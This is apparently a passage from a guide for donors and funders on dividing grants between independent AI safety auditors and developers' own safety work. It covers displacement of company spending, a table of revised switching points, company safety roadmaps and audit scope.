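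Other employees' giving is the main reason to revise this plan. These employees have already pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and if a thousandth of that went to auditors, it would exceed the example's $20 million of existing spending. When the stock rises, these donors all become richer at once, so each dollar does less good in the areas they all support. The employee should therefore set the gift in dollars, sell early once the rules allow it, and ask what colleagues have funded before each payment. If auditors are short of people but not money, the next payment should go to training or to developer work with low displacement.

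### When to revise the split

A funder should write down its A/B before it looks at recipients, so that a likable applicant can't influence it. It can then revise the other inputs as it learns more. Unless otherwise stated, these examples use a $10 million grant and the starting values.

| New fact | What changes | New switching points for A/B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers had already promised the work | d rises to 0.9 | 40 and 50 |
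| Other payers add $40 million of auditing | T rises to 60 | 3.1 and 3.4 |
| Developers halve their safety spending | S falls to 100 | 4 and 5.3 |

The last row assumes that displacement stays at 0.5, which is optimistic. A company that has just cut its safety budget may cut it again when a grant arrives. The funder should ask for a spending commitment before treating the cut as a funding opportunity.

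Some of these facts will come out in the coming weeks. By 31 December the six companies in the White House accord should also announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, and they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January, as Stan reports. A funder can compare developers' proposals with each roadmap. If a control is on it, the company has said it will do the work, so a grant would probably displace much of the company's own spending. Work not on the roadmap is a better candidate for a grant, provided the company agrees to use the result.

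For audits, the funder should find out which auditor each company hired, who is paying and what the auditor may publish. A company that pays for a broad audit has raised T, so donors should look for work outside that audit's scope. If a company hires a firm for a narrow test with a private report, the gap remains and donors can fund someone to examine what the firm left out.

Small changes in A/B don't justify moving a grant, because the two choices are worth nearly the same near a switching point and an auditor that loses its funding may lose staff it can't replace. The funder should move uncommitted money first and let existing contracts run unless the recipient loses access, gives up its right to publish or misreports its work. A review every six months is enough for most grants, with an earlier one after a serious incident, a new audit law or a public refusal of access.
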